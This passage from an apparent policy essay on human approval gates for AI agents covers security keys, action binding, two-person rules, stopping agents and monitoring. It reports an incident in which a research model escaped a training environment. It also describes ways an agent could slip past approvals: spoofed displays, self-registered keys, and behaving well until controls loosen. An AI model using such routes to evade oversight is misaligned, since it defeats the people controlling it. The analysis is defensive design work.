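Reading data can also be risky, since an agent can pass on what it has read. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under a rule that requires approval to send anything to an unlisted destination once the agent has read data. The rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace, while a rule that only separated reading from writing would have stopped 18. The difference of 11 came entirely from treating web requests as a possible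 way to send data out. Across 1,209 harmless runs, approval requests rose only from 1,895 to 1,904. The automated check for routine work should therefore consider the whole session, not just the latest command.

The table's requirements for payments are stricter than Stripe's. Stripe's default rules for agents require approval for refunds, canceled subscriptions, outgoing payments and transfers, payouts and currency conversions. Stripe calls this "two-party approval", but an agent that makes a request counts as one of the parties, and even a business with a single employee can turn it on. Reviewers can approve in a web browser or a phone app, so one person can authorize an agent's request remotely. That is enough for a refund but not for a payment that could ruin the company, because a criminal would have to fool only one person. Stripe also keeps requests open for 14 days, and the reason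 for a large payment can disappear much sooner.

The requirement in the row on an agent's own controls will annoy developers, who change permissions every day. It becomes bearable if administrators set outer limits, so that one user can approve a change within those limits and only a change to the limits themselves requires two keyholders. Stripe lets customers require approval before anybody creates, edits or deletes an approval rule, but this protection is not among its defaults for agents.

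Anthropic goes further in *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for its coding agent. By default, an automated check blocks the agent from granting access rights, approving its own code, disabling the automated tests on that code, or launching another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox. For several blocked actions, though, one user can lift the block by explicitly asking for the action. That is reasonable on a developer's own project, but on a company's shared systems it lets anyone using the agent override the rule alone.

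AWS puts data deletion in its stricter tier and lets the customer choose between one reviewer, several, or approval through a separate channel. Anthropic's more exact list blocks mass deletion in cloud storage and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began, but is more lenient about things the agent made itself. That distinction is worth copying, because an agent should be able to delete a test database it built an hour earlier. The word "tested" in the table also matters, because companies often don't discover that a backup doesn't work until they need it.

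Neither AWS nor Stripe mentions model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, presumably because few of their customers have weights worth stealing. The row covers only copies that leave secured storage, so it doesn't restrict the routine copying involved in training and evaluation. Anthropic already has a two-party rule for its own weights. For releases, the table separates models that stay on the company's servers from those that anybody can download, because a company can switch off a hosted model, though it can't undo what people have already done with it. Releases require a key as well as committee approval, to prevent an agent that runs the release process from publishing before the committee has met.

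The laboratory row requires a person on site because a remote approver can't see whether a colleague is standing next to the machine. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in businesses, lists restarting a safety-critical industrial process among the actions that should wait for human approval, but doesn't specify where the approver should be. Approving each action separately could take hundreds of touches a day in a busy laboratory. A keyholder could instead approve a whole experiment at once, as long as the approval fixes the materials, quantities and order of steps.

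### Stopping an agent

Stopping an agent should take one person or none. A needless stop usually loses some work, but a late stop lets the harm continue, and each extra approver makes a late stop more likely. Nobody should need a security key to stop an agent either, since they may not have it with them.

An unreliable shutdown mechanism can delay stopping an AI agent by hours, as an incident at OpenAI shows. On September 20, 2026, a research model got out of a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

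In November, OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, including a central halt for research jobs. A separate post on this system, *Control Room*, puts the delay between a decision to stop a job and the end of its output at 35 seconds or less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models watch the research models and, depending on the risk, either raise an alert or pause the job themselves. The software that runs the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests more output. This software stores recent permissions for a short time, which causes the delay.

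If Control Room breaks down or somebody disables it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. This should stop every connected model, unlike the broken shutdown in September, which left a model running. But it also means one fault can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. A sudden halt is easier to tolerate in research than in a hospital, where agents may be handling drug orders and stopping them could hurt somebody.

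OpenAI also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under the policy in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

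In a monitoring system that OpenAI built for long-running models, the monitor can pause a session by itself, but the user decides whether it continues. Restarting a suspended action should require at least the approval that the action itself would have needed. Otherwise, an agent could get a refused action through by having somebody restart it.

Stopping an agent can be dangerous. A chemical reactor may still need cooling, and a half-finished database transfer can be worse than either the old version or the new one. For such work, the rule should define a safe stop, in which the agent finishes or reverses the current step and starts no new one. Attackers may also want to stop an agent that defends a network. One person should still be able to stop that agent, but everyone responsible for the network should hear about it immediately.

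### Authorizing emergency actions in advance

An agent that finds malicious software spreading through a company at three in the morning can't wait for two keyholders to wake up and find their keys. The keyholders can sign an emergency plan in advance instead. Their signatures cover the plan's exact text, so the agent can't later broaden what it allows.

Such a plan is a standing approval and needs tight limits. It might let the agent disconnect up to 20 laptops for up to four hours and suspend any login the attacker has used, but not erase anything. AWS advises tying each standing approval to a specific command, kind of input or resource, and keeping it easy to revoke. It rules out approvals that cover every future operation of a given type. The plan should also expire, perhaps after three months, so somebody has to reread it.

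Reversible measures suit these plans best. In finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classifies placing a hold or blocking a card as partially reversible, while *A Unified Policy Architecture* requires human approval to permanently block a bank account. An agent could therefore freeze a suspicious account at once, and a person could decide in the morning whether to close it. If the agent was wrong, the customer may be inconvenienced overnight but keeps the account.

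Attackers can exploit an emergency plan by setting off the alarm themselves to try to make the agent lock everybody out. The cap of 20 laptops limits the damage. To go beyond the cap, the agent needs an on-call keyholder, and a company that expects to need one at night has to pay somebody to keep a key within reach. No plan should authorize the few actions that are both urgent and irreversible, such as attacking the servers an intrusion seems to come from, because the agent may have identified the wrong servers and nobody would have time to notice.

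### When to relax a gate

A long run of harmless actions supports removing a gate less strongly than people expect. If an agent does harm at a rate *h* per action, and its actions are independent, the chance of *n* harmless actions in a row is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *h* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate. After 1,000 harmless actions the bound is about 0.3%, which means an agent that does harm three times in every thousand actions on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing that run.

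Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on the possible loss. For routine edits that could lose $2,000, a gate with a catch rate of 80% is worth at most $4.80 per edit, so a company can drop an $8 review. For deletions of backups, the same record leaves the gate worth up to $120,000 per order, against a cost of $50. Putting the bound into the cost test shows that a company should keep the gate until the number of clean actions, *n*, exceeds 3*qL*/*c*, where *q* is the catch rate, *L* is the possible loss and *c* is the cost of the gate per action. That takes about 600 clean edits, or 2.4 million clean deletions of backups. No company will reach 2.4 million, so track records can justify relaxing the gates only on frequent actions with fairly small possible losses.

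An action should also count as "clean" only if somebody checked the result, since the absence of complaints may only mean that nobody has looked. A harmful request that the approver refused still counts against the agent, because the count is meant to show what would happen without the gate. One harmful action raises the bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*. The count starts again with each new model, tool or kind of task, and because companies replace their models every few months, many counts will stay small.

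Relaxing a gate in steps is safer. The company might move a class of actions from one keyholder to one remote approver, or send a random one in twenty requests to a person and let the rest through, which would also keep providing evidence. If a harmful action gets through, the old gate should return automatically. Gates should not be relaxed this way for changes to the agent's own controls or for losses that can't be priced. An agent that wanted to misuse looser controls would have reason to behave well until it got them.

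## Choosing the device and what a touch proves

Once an action class needs a keyholder, someone has to choose the device that person will use. Most companies will think of security keys first, because many employees already carry one. But engineers designed these keys for login, so a touch can be strong evidence of who logged in without showing much about what that person agreed to.

### A security-key approval, step by step

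WebAuthn is the standard for the exchange between a website and the browser, and CTAP is the standard for the exchange between the computer and the key. W3C, the main standards body for the web, finalized the third version of WebAuthn, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August. The FIDO Alliance (2026) published CTAP 2.3 in February.

Suppose an engineer named Dana has registered her key with the service that releases her company's software. At registration, the key created a secret key *s* for that site and gave the service the matching public key *p*. A later approval goes like this:

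1. The service sends Dana's browser a challenge, normally a long random value that it will accept only once.
2. The browser writes a short record, called the client data, with the challenge and the web address of the page that made the request. It sends the key a hash of this record (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data) and the site's identity, which is a domain name such as example.com.
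3. The key looks for a secret key that it created for that site. If it has none, the approval ends there.
4. The key waits at least ten seconds for Dana to touch it.
5. After the touch, the key signs a message and the browser passes the signature to the service.
6. The service checks the signature and what it covers.

The signature is

σ = Sign(*s*, *A* ‖ H(*C*)),

where *C* is the client data, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the key joins the two pieces end to end. *A*, the authenticator data, contains a hash of the site's identity, a set of yes-or-no flags and a counter. In an ordinary login, *A* takes up 37 bytes and the hash 32, so Dana's key signs 69 bytes, none of which describes an action in words.

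The service verifies the signature σ with the public key *p* and then checks the signed contents. The challenge must match the one the service sent, which prevents anyone from reusing an earlier approval. The address and site identity must be the service's own, which defeats lookalike websites because the browser, not Dana, fills in the address. If the key keeps a counter, it should be higher than last time. If it isn't, somebody may have copied the key, though a malfunction can also cause this.

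These checks work very well against thieves and fake websites. They do little to stop an agent in Dana's own browser, because the agent is on the genuine site, sends genuine requests, and lacks only the touch.

### What the flags record

Two of the flags matter for a rule on physical presence. The "user presence" flag records that somebody touched the key or did something equivalent, and the "user verification" flag records that the device also checked a PIN or a fingerprint. A service must always check the user presence flag, but it enforces user verification only if it has set verification to "required".

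A PIN doesn't replace the touch. If Dana types her PIN on the computer, CTAP counts that as verification but normally not as presence. Contactless cards without a button need no touch, because placing the card on a reader counts as presence for two minutes or until one approval uses it up. The cardholder may have put the card down before the request existed, so a device that waits for a touch after the request arrives is better for high-stakes actions.

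Verification also does not identify a person by name. W3C notes that several people may enroll their fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN, and the service will treat them as the same user. Linking that user to a named person depends on the company's records.

A bigger problem for agents is that WebAuthn doesn't require hardware. A program can act as the authenticator and set the presence flag without anyone touching anything. Attestation protects against this. It is a signed statement, usually traceable to the maker, about the model of device that created the key pair. Without attestation, a service can't tell a security key from a program that imitates one. Another flag shows whether the device lets software copy the secret key elsewhere, as many phones and password managers do with passkeys.

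For actions that need a keyholder, a company should accept only device models it has approved, verified by attestation, and reject any secret key that can leave its device. Registering a new key should require two keyholders, because an agent that could register its own key would no longer need a person's touch.

### What the touch leaves open

Under W3C's definition, user consent "encompasses reading and understanding prompts", and the standard describes the touch as a gesture people often use to indicate it. But none of the six steps tests whether Dana read or understood anything. Her key has no screen, so the browser shows the prompt, on the same computer where an agent may be working. The key receives only a hash of the client data, so it couldn't display the contents even if it had a screen.

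Touching a key to approve an agent's database change doesn't prove that the person understood the change. Dana's signature would be just as valid if her screen had described a corrected typo, so evidence of what she believed she was approving has to come from what the screen showed her. An article on new Yubico firmware, republished by the FIDO Alliance, therefore goes too far in claiming that the touch proves a human "consciously authorized that specific action".

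### Binding the signature to the action

For action binding, the signature must cover the exact action the service will carry out, and the approver must read that same action on a display the agent can't alter.

Companies can do the first part with the keys they already own. Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* describes replacing the random challenge with a hash of the file that somebody wants to sign. For an approval, the service can write out the action in full, add a fresh random number *r* and send

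challenge = H(*action* ‖ *r*).

The key signs this like any other challenge. The service keeps the text and the random number *r*, and carries out only the action described in the text it kept. Without *r*, an approval to pay a supplier $500 in May would also match an identical payment in June.

European law has required this kind of binding for most online payments since September 2019. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets technical rules for payment security, calls it "dynamic linking". The bank or other payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and a change to either must invalidate it. A code for paying €40 to a bookshop therefore cannot authorize a payment of €4,000 to somebody else. For a batch of payments, one code can cover the total and the listed payees. The article also requires the provider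 to protect the amount and payee throughout, including when it displays them, so it addresses both parts of action binding.

A payer can use a security key for such payments. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists support for Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard. The browser shows the amount and payee in its own window and adds them to the client data that the key signs. This protects the payer from a malicious web page, but not from software that has taken over the browser.

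The payment rule is simple because the amount and the payee capture most of what matters about a payment. For other actions, the company has to work out which details belong in the text. An order to delete a database should name the database and its account, and state whether the backups will also be deleted. If the text omits the backups, Dana could sign the order without knowing that it deletes them too.

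Yubico's new firmware, released on July 21, 2026, includes a preview of a more direct method. An ordinary key always signs *A* ‖ H(*C*), so only software that understands WebAuthn can check the result. With the signing extension, the key signs exactly the bytes it receives. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* suggests using it for contracts, PDFs and software releases, with one touch per signature. Lundberg (2024) proposed the idea to W3C in *Add "sign" extension*, with a separate secret key for signing so that nobody can pass off a login request as a document.

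However, the message signed through the extension lacks the presence flag that a presence rule needs, because it contains only the bytes that the key received. Each signing key has its own policy on touch and verification. Yubico's developer reference shows that software chooses this policy when it asks the device to create the key, and Lundberg expected some of these keys to be "possibly unattended". A service should therefore establish a signing key's policy when it enrolls the key, because it can't determine the policy from a signature later.

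One device can also produce any number of public keys that outsiders can't link to one another. This protects privacy in a digital identity wallet, but an auditor needs to link the keys, so the company has to record which public key belongs to which keyholder.

The extension isn't ready. Yubico tells customers not to use it in production, and the blog self issued, by a former WebAuthn editor, lists it among the additions still to come after the August standard. It also doesn't solve the display problem, because the computer usually hashes the document first, so the key receives a short string that means nothing to a person.

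### Why the approver needs another screen

In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) studied the display problem mathematically. They asked when a person can communicate securely with a server through a computer that an attacker completely controls, assuming the person can't do cryptography in their head. They modeled the person, the machines and the channels between them as a network, and determined which networks allow a secure protocol.

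If a person can reach the server only through a computer, the server can't verify what they approved. Everything the person reads and sends passes through the computer, so a compromised one can show a request for $50, collect the person's response and attach it to a request for $50,000. The server can't distinguish the result from an honest approval. A password doesn't help because the computer sees it too, and nobody can compute a signature over the amount in their head.

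A person can communicate securely with a server through a compromised computer if they also have a trustworthy device that they can use directly and that shares keys with the server. The keys protect the device's messages as they pass through the computer. Some banks' card readers work this way. The customer types the amount and account number into the reader, which uses its secret key to compute a code from them. The customer then copies the code onto the bank's web page. If malware on the computer changes the amount, the code no longer matches. The malware can still block the message, so no protocol of this kind guarantees that an approval arrives, and a service has to treat a missing approval as a refusal.

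*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) extended this line of work to agents in October. It proves that no protocol can secure an approval routed entirely through a machine the agent controls, and that a separate device helps only if it meets further conditions, such as proving to the service that its key is genuine.

These are worst-case results, and most agents don't control the whole computer. A coding agent in a working sandbox can't redraw the browser window, so a prompt on the same laptop is probably good enough for a small, reversible action. The company should assume the worst case for actions that need a keyholder, because it put them in that class to avoid losses it couldn't reverse.

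Cryptocurrency owners have used separate screens for years. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the owner's secret key, shows a transaction's amount and destination on its own screen, and signs the transaction when the owner presses a button. Malware on the laptop can change the request, but the wallet's screen will show the changed version.

Android's Protected Confirmation feature once offered something similar on phones. A part of the phone isolated from the operating system displayed the prompt and signed the message together with a hash of what it had displayed. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, the feature ended because few developers adopted it and it was costly to maintain. That is a pity, since a phone is the one separate screen that nearly every approver already carries.

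A company can get much of the same benefit by giving keyholders a second computer, such as a locked-down tablet, that no agent can reach. The service sends the text of the action straight to the tablet, where the keyholder reads it and touches an ordinary security key plugged into the tablet. A tablet is harder to secure than a hardware wallet because it runs far more software, but its screen can fit a long list of databases, which a wallet's can't.

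On any of these devices, the service should generate the displayed text from the request it is about to carry out. If the agent writes the text, the description is untrustworthy even when the screen displays it accurately.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea, even though it had several signers with hardware devices. AI agents played no part in it, but it is the best test so far of how much protection devices and signatures provide when the display is wrong.

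Bybit kept the stolen funds in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. The signers, including chief executive Ben Zhou, believed they were approving a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets, because attackers had altered the wallet provider's web page to show one. The request sent to the signers' devices would give the attackers control of the wallet, but the devices didn't display this in terms a person could readily understand. The signers approved the request, and the attackers emptied the wallet.

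The arrangement involved more than one person, each with a physical device, and their signatures covered the exact transaction that the network then executed. It lacked only the second part of action binding, because nobody read the real action in plain language on a display that the attackers hadn't influenced. More signers would have added little protection if they had relied on the same page.

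People can't reliably check technical data by looking at it, though perhaps the signers should have looked harder at their devices. It would have been better if the devices had translated the request into a sentence such as "this replaces the program that controls the wallet". If a device can't do that, a second computer with different software can decode the request, and the signers can compare the result with what the web page shows. The wallet could also have delayed any change of control by a day or two, whoever had signed it.

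A device with a screen qualifies for an action class only if approvers can understand the requests it shows. Before buying devices, a company should send each model a realistic request from every class it will cover and ask an approver to explain what the screen shows. If the approver can't, the device offers little more protection for that class than a security key with no screen.

### What each method proves

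The table compares the main ways to approve an action. Except where noted, the assumption is that the agent may control the approver's everyday computer but not their other devices.

| Method | Did a person do something physical? | Who was it? | Does the approval cover the exact action? | Did the approver see the real action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Not shown; software can read and enter a code | Anyone or anything with access to the inbox | Only if the service ties the code to the action | Only if they read the email on a device the agent can't alter |
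| Phone prompt | Weak evidence from a tap; better from a fingerprint or face check | Somebody who can unlock the phone | Only if the service ties the approval to the action | Yes, if the service writes the text and the agent can't reach the phone |
| Security key at login | Yes | Somebody who has the key, and its PIN or fingerprint if required | No, only the login | No |
| Security key with the action in the challenge | Yes | As above | Yes | Not shown, unless a separate screen displays it |
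| Device with its own screen | Yes | Somebody who has the device, and its PIN if required | Yes | Yes, if the device can put the action into plain words |
| Attendance at a site | Yes | A named person, if a guard or colleague checks | Only if they also sign the action | They can see the room, but the screens there may be wrong |

An emailed code is the weakest method and the easiest to mistake for a strong one. If an agent can read the inbox, a correct code shows only that either the person or the agent read the email. Many people give an agent that access to handle routine correspondence, and may forget that a bank or cloud provider sends its codes to the same address.

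Phone prompts vary in quality more than any other method. A prompt that shows the full action and requires a fingerprint can be quite good, while one that reads "Approve sign-in?" is nearly worthless for authorizing an action. A company also has to check what happens when somebody loses the phone, because an approval gate is only as strong as the weakest method it accepts. Breckenridge and colleagues note that login apps often fall back on text messages or on restoring the account from a backup.

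Requiring a security key at login prevents an agent from opening a new session by itself. *Security Key*, a page by the key maker Ledger, calls this one of the most direct ways to keep a human in the loop without building a separate approval system. The protection is worth having, but the same page acknowledges that the agent can use any session its user has already opened.

Only going to the site lets the approver check physical conditions, such as whether the guard is on a centrifuge. The trip adds less for purely digital actions, because someone who reads a false description on a terminal in a locked room is no better informed than someone who reads it at home. The room may well contain a terminal that agents can't reach, though.

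These differences suggest a device for each kind of approver. A remote approver can use a phone prompt if the agent can't access the phone. A single keyholder can use a security key whose challenge includes the action, with a separate screen for reading the action. If two keyholders must approve, each should have either a device with its own screen or a tablet reserved for approvals. Emailed codes shouldn't count toward these requirements.

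### Publishing a software package

*Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan's design from November 2026, puts a separate program between an agent and the services it uses. This program keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, where the agent can't read them. Ganesan hasn't yet built a full version, so nobody knows how well it works in practice.

Suppose an agent on Dana's laptop has finished version 4.2 of a package called invoice-tools. It wants to publish the package to a public registry, from which thousands of companies will download it. Dana has already signed a mandate, which is a statement of what the agent may do. The mandate names the registry, the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date, and it limits what the agent may pass to other agents. She signed it with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge. Publishing needs fresh approval,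 so the request goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks to publish. The program that runs the agent takes the registry's address from the live connection, so the agent can't substitute another.
2. The registry sends a challenge. The authenticator checks that the mandate allows this action at this registry and hasn't expired.
3. The authenticator writes a record with the registry's address, the challenge, the mandate's hash, a counter and the action.
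4. It sends a summary of that one action to Dana's phone. If she agrees, her passkey signs a hash of the record.
5. The authenticator attaches her approval and signs with the agent's key.
6. The registry checks both signatures, the challenge, the counter and the mandate. It then issues an access token, a temporary pass that works only with the agent's key.

The agent can't reuse Dana's approval for version 4.3, because the record contains a challenge that the registry accepts only once. But if the record identifies the package only by name and version number, the agent could use that number to upload files Dana has never seen. The record should therefore include a hash of the package file, and the registry should refuse any other file. The access token should also be limited to that file, since a token that allows any publishing would let the agent publish other files without a new approval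 until it expires.

Dana can't judge a package by its hash. If the agent has no control over the company's build system, that system could build the package from source code that a colleague has reviewed and confirm that the hashes match. It could then list the changes since version 4.1, for example three edited files, one new outside library, and nothing new that runs during installation. Dana may well ask why an invoicing tool needs the new library. The agent might still give a false answer that persuades her to approve, but she would at least be approving the package she had read about.

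The display is the weakest part of the design. Dana's phone is separate from her laptop, but the summary it shows comes from the authenticator on the laptop, and her passkey signs a hash of the record rather than the words she reads. Ganesan's analysis excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine. An agent that gained those rights could show Dana a summary that didn't match the record, just as the web page at Bybit didn't match the transaction. A safer design would have the registry send the record straight to an app on the phone, which would turn it into plain words and compute the hash itself.

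Dana's passkey should also stay on one device, as Ganesan recommends, because a copy synced to her laptop could let the agent give the approval itself. If invoice-tools installs its updates automatically on customers' machines, one approver is not enough. Ganesan's design attaches one person's approval to each record, so the registry would have to require a second signature over the same record, from someone else who had read it on a different screen.

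## Requiring two people or a key ceremony

A second signature on a software release adds protection only if the second person might notice something the first missed or refuse something the first accepted. If both read the same summary and trust each other, the second signature may add little but delay. The two-person rule that US missile crews have followed since the Cold War illustrates what makes a second person useful.

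### Two officers and two locks

Two officers at a time control a group of Minuteman nuclear missiles from a launch control center. When a launch order arrives, both compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. If both agree that the order is valid, they turn their launch keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another center must also verify the code and turn its own two keys before the missiles launch.

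The locks, the keys and the distance between the slots prevent either officer from acting alone. A company can get part of this protection by issuing two security keys, but it also has to check whether anyone could use both. For example, an administrator who can register a new key in a colleague's name could act as both keyholders.

The officers also need separate evidence, so each looks at the code instead of taking the other's word for it. The Air Force requires both to know the task well enough to spot the other's mistakes. A finance officer who countersigns database deletions would not meet that requirement, however senior. The signers at Bybit each had a device but lacked separate evidence, because they all relied on one altered web page to see what they were signing.

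Either officer can stop that crew's keys from working by not turning one, but this protects people only if the officers can actually refuse. In a company, the second approver should report to a different manager from the first and lose nothing if the action doesn't happen.

The Pentagon also screens everyone with access to nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program evaluates their work and home lives, and people can lose access, temporarily or permanently, after a serious disruption in either. Under the program's rules, losing access is not a punishment. That policy is worth copying, because keyholders who are drinking heavily or deep in debt are more likely to say so if they would only have to give up the key for a few months. Few companies could justify such intrusive checks for ordinary software, but they could let keyholders step down without giving a reason.

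The crew checks that a launch order is genuine, but not whether it is a good one. In late 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from training, argued that he had no need to know whether an order was lawful, and discharged him in 1975 for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". Hering had found a real gap, because the two-person rule doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch alone.

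A company can easily reproduce this gap. Two keyholders may confirm that a request to widen an agent's permissions came from the head of engineering, while each assumes that somebody else has decided whether it is wise. The rule should therefore specify whether keyholders are to check that a request is authentic, judge whether it should go ahead, or both. If they are to judge it, they need time, evidence and protection from the treatment Hering got.

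### The arithmetic of two misses

Suppose each of two approvers misses a harmful action with probability *m*. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss it with probability *m*². Usually the misses are related, because an action that looks innocent to one person tends to look innocent to the next. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that both people always miss the same actions. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each person's result has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*), and the covariance of the two results is *r* times that. The chance that both miss is *m*² plus the covariance:

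P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

For the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, *m* was 0.864. The table compares a pair of such approvers with a pair of attentive ones.

| Correlation between misses | Catch rate of a pair who each catch 13.6% | Catch rate of a pair who each catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 80% |

Two inattentive approvers are a weak check even if they work independently. It would take about eleven such approvers, also working independently, to match one person who catches 80%. Before paying for a second approver, a company should consider whether the money would do more good if spent on better evidence for the first.

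A second approver can still be worth the cost when the potential loss is large enough. In the earlier example, an order to delete backups carried an expected loss of $5,000. At a correlation of *r* = 0.5, a second inattentive approver would reduce that loss by about $294 and cost $25 of an engineer's time. The second approver would cost more than they save only if the correlation exceeded about 0.96.

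That calculation assumes that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone, which is doubtful. If the testers' individual catch rate fell from 13.6% to 7% because each relied on the other, a pair whose misses were unrelated would catch no more than one tester working alone. For approvers who catch 80% alone, a second person stops helping if each person's rate falls to about 55%.

The formula covers honest mistakes. A two-person rule also protects against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, and it can help a great deal in those cases even if the second person is not especially observant. A thief with one key has to obtain another, and an employee planning a theft has to recruit an accomplice or fool a colleague. This protection is probably the better reason to require two people for most of the actions that the earlier table assigns to them.

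### Evidence from hospitals and a bribery game

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient gets them, but the results of this two-person checking have been disappointing. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses checking and 2.98 with one. That is a 29% reduction, but it took about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

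In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses completed a check for over 90% of them, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second what to expect, for instance by reading out the dose. Among the doses that required a double check, those that got one did not have a significantly lower error rate than those that didn't.

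When one nurse announces the answer and the other agrees, their misses are probably very highly correlated, so this is roughly what the formula predicts. Work pressure also leads nurses to skip or shorten the check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the reasons, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse, and a feeling that the risk is low. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item they did most often.

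The research doesn't establish that a second check is useless, though. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review by Koyama and colleagues found that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, doesn't effectively reduce errors. That finding may not apply to independent checks, because most studies comparing single with double checks never established whether the second check was independent, as *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* points out. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, linked double-checking to lower odds that an error was harmful, but the audit can't rule out that wards with more double-checking were also safer in other ways.

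Two people may not resist temptation better than one, either. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab*, ran a bribery game in which either one person or a pair acting together played the official. Requiring a joint decision made corrupt choices more common. The pairs' messages suggest that arguments about profit drove out concern for the people the bribe would hurt. A laboratory game with small sums is weak evidence about senior engineers, who could lose their careers. Still, the result is a reason to have approvers record their decisions separately before they talk, and to choose a second approver who has no share in the gains.

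An approval gate should send the request to each approver directly and hide the first answer until the second has arrived. The approvers could also have different tasks. For a deletion, one could phone the database's owner while the other restores a sample from the remaining copy.

### Two parties for model weights

Anthropic uses a two-person rule to protect its model weights from theft. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

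This design has several strengths. The second party decides on each request when it is made, so a permission granted months earlier can't cover a new copy. The written justification gives the second party something to question. Someone who takes over one employee's account will also find it harder to reach the weights with that account alone, which is the benefit Anthropic emphasizes.

But permission to access the weights covers whatever the employee does with them until it expires, even if the employee gave a truthful reason and later does something else. The description also requires a security key only from the person requesting access, and doesn't specify what the second party must check. A stricter rule for copies that leave secured storage would have both parties sign the file's identity and destination.

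Anthropic says the security standard that this system supports covers threats from employees who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have standing access or can request temporary access. Requiring a second party may well deter such insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be highly protected against them.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a slow enough connection would give staff time to notice a theft before the thief had a full copy. The company called these controls preliminary in 2025. For other actions that require two people, a delay after the second signature could also give staff time to notice a problem.

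### Can an AI be the second party?

On catch rate alone, an AI is a much better second reviewer than another tired person. In Anthropic's test, a person and the automated check together would have caught about 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with at most 25.4% for two people.

Even so, the AI shouldn't count toward a two-person rule. Software can't supply physical presence, so if an AI filled one of the two places, an attacker who controlled the company's systems might need to get only one person to touch a key. An AI reviewer also can't be held responsible for a decision as an employee can, and it may share weaknesses with the agent it checks. If both run on the same model, or on models the same company trained on similar data, a text that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other. A model with a harmful goal might also approve actions that serve that goal when reviewing a copy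 of itself. Using a different company's model reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

An AI reviewer can still have a veto. The service would send a request to the two keyholders only after the reviewer had passed it. A refusal would go to a person, who could overrule it with a written reason. A mistaken refusal would then cause some delay, and both keyholders would still have to approve any request the reviewer passed by mistake.

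Anthropic makes a similar distinction for code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to work that people have already approved. It requires additional reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure and to code repositories that contain model weights.

### A ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented key ceremony protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered a translation on the way. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names, explains in *Inside the Room* that these signatures form a chain. The root key, at the top, signs a second key, which signs the data in the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .com and .org. ICANN's affiliate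 Public Technical Identifiers, which performs the functions known as IANA, holds the root key, and the company Verisign holds the second key.

The root key exists only inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the key, and in encrypted backups. IANA keeps the modules at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Staff and volunteers normally meet at one of them four times a year. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out who does what:

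1. Before the meeting, IANA's staff write the script. They receive Verisign's request for signatures and confirm its hash with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call.
2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together, since neither may be there alone. The administrator runs the ceremony, and the witness checks that everyone follows the script.
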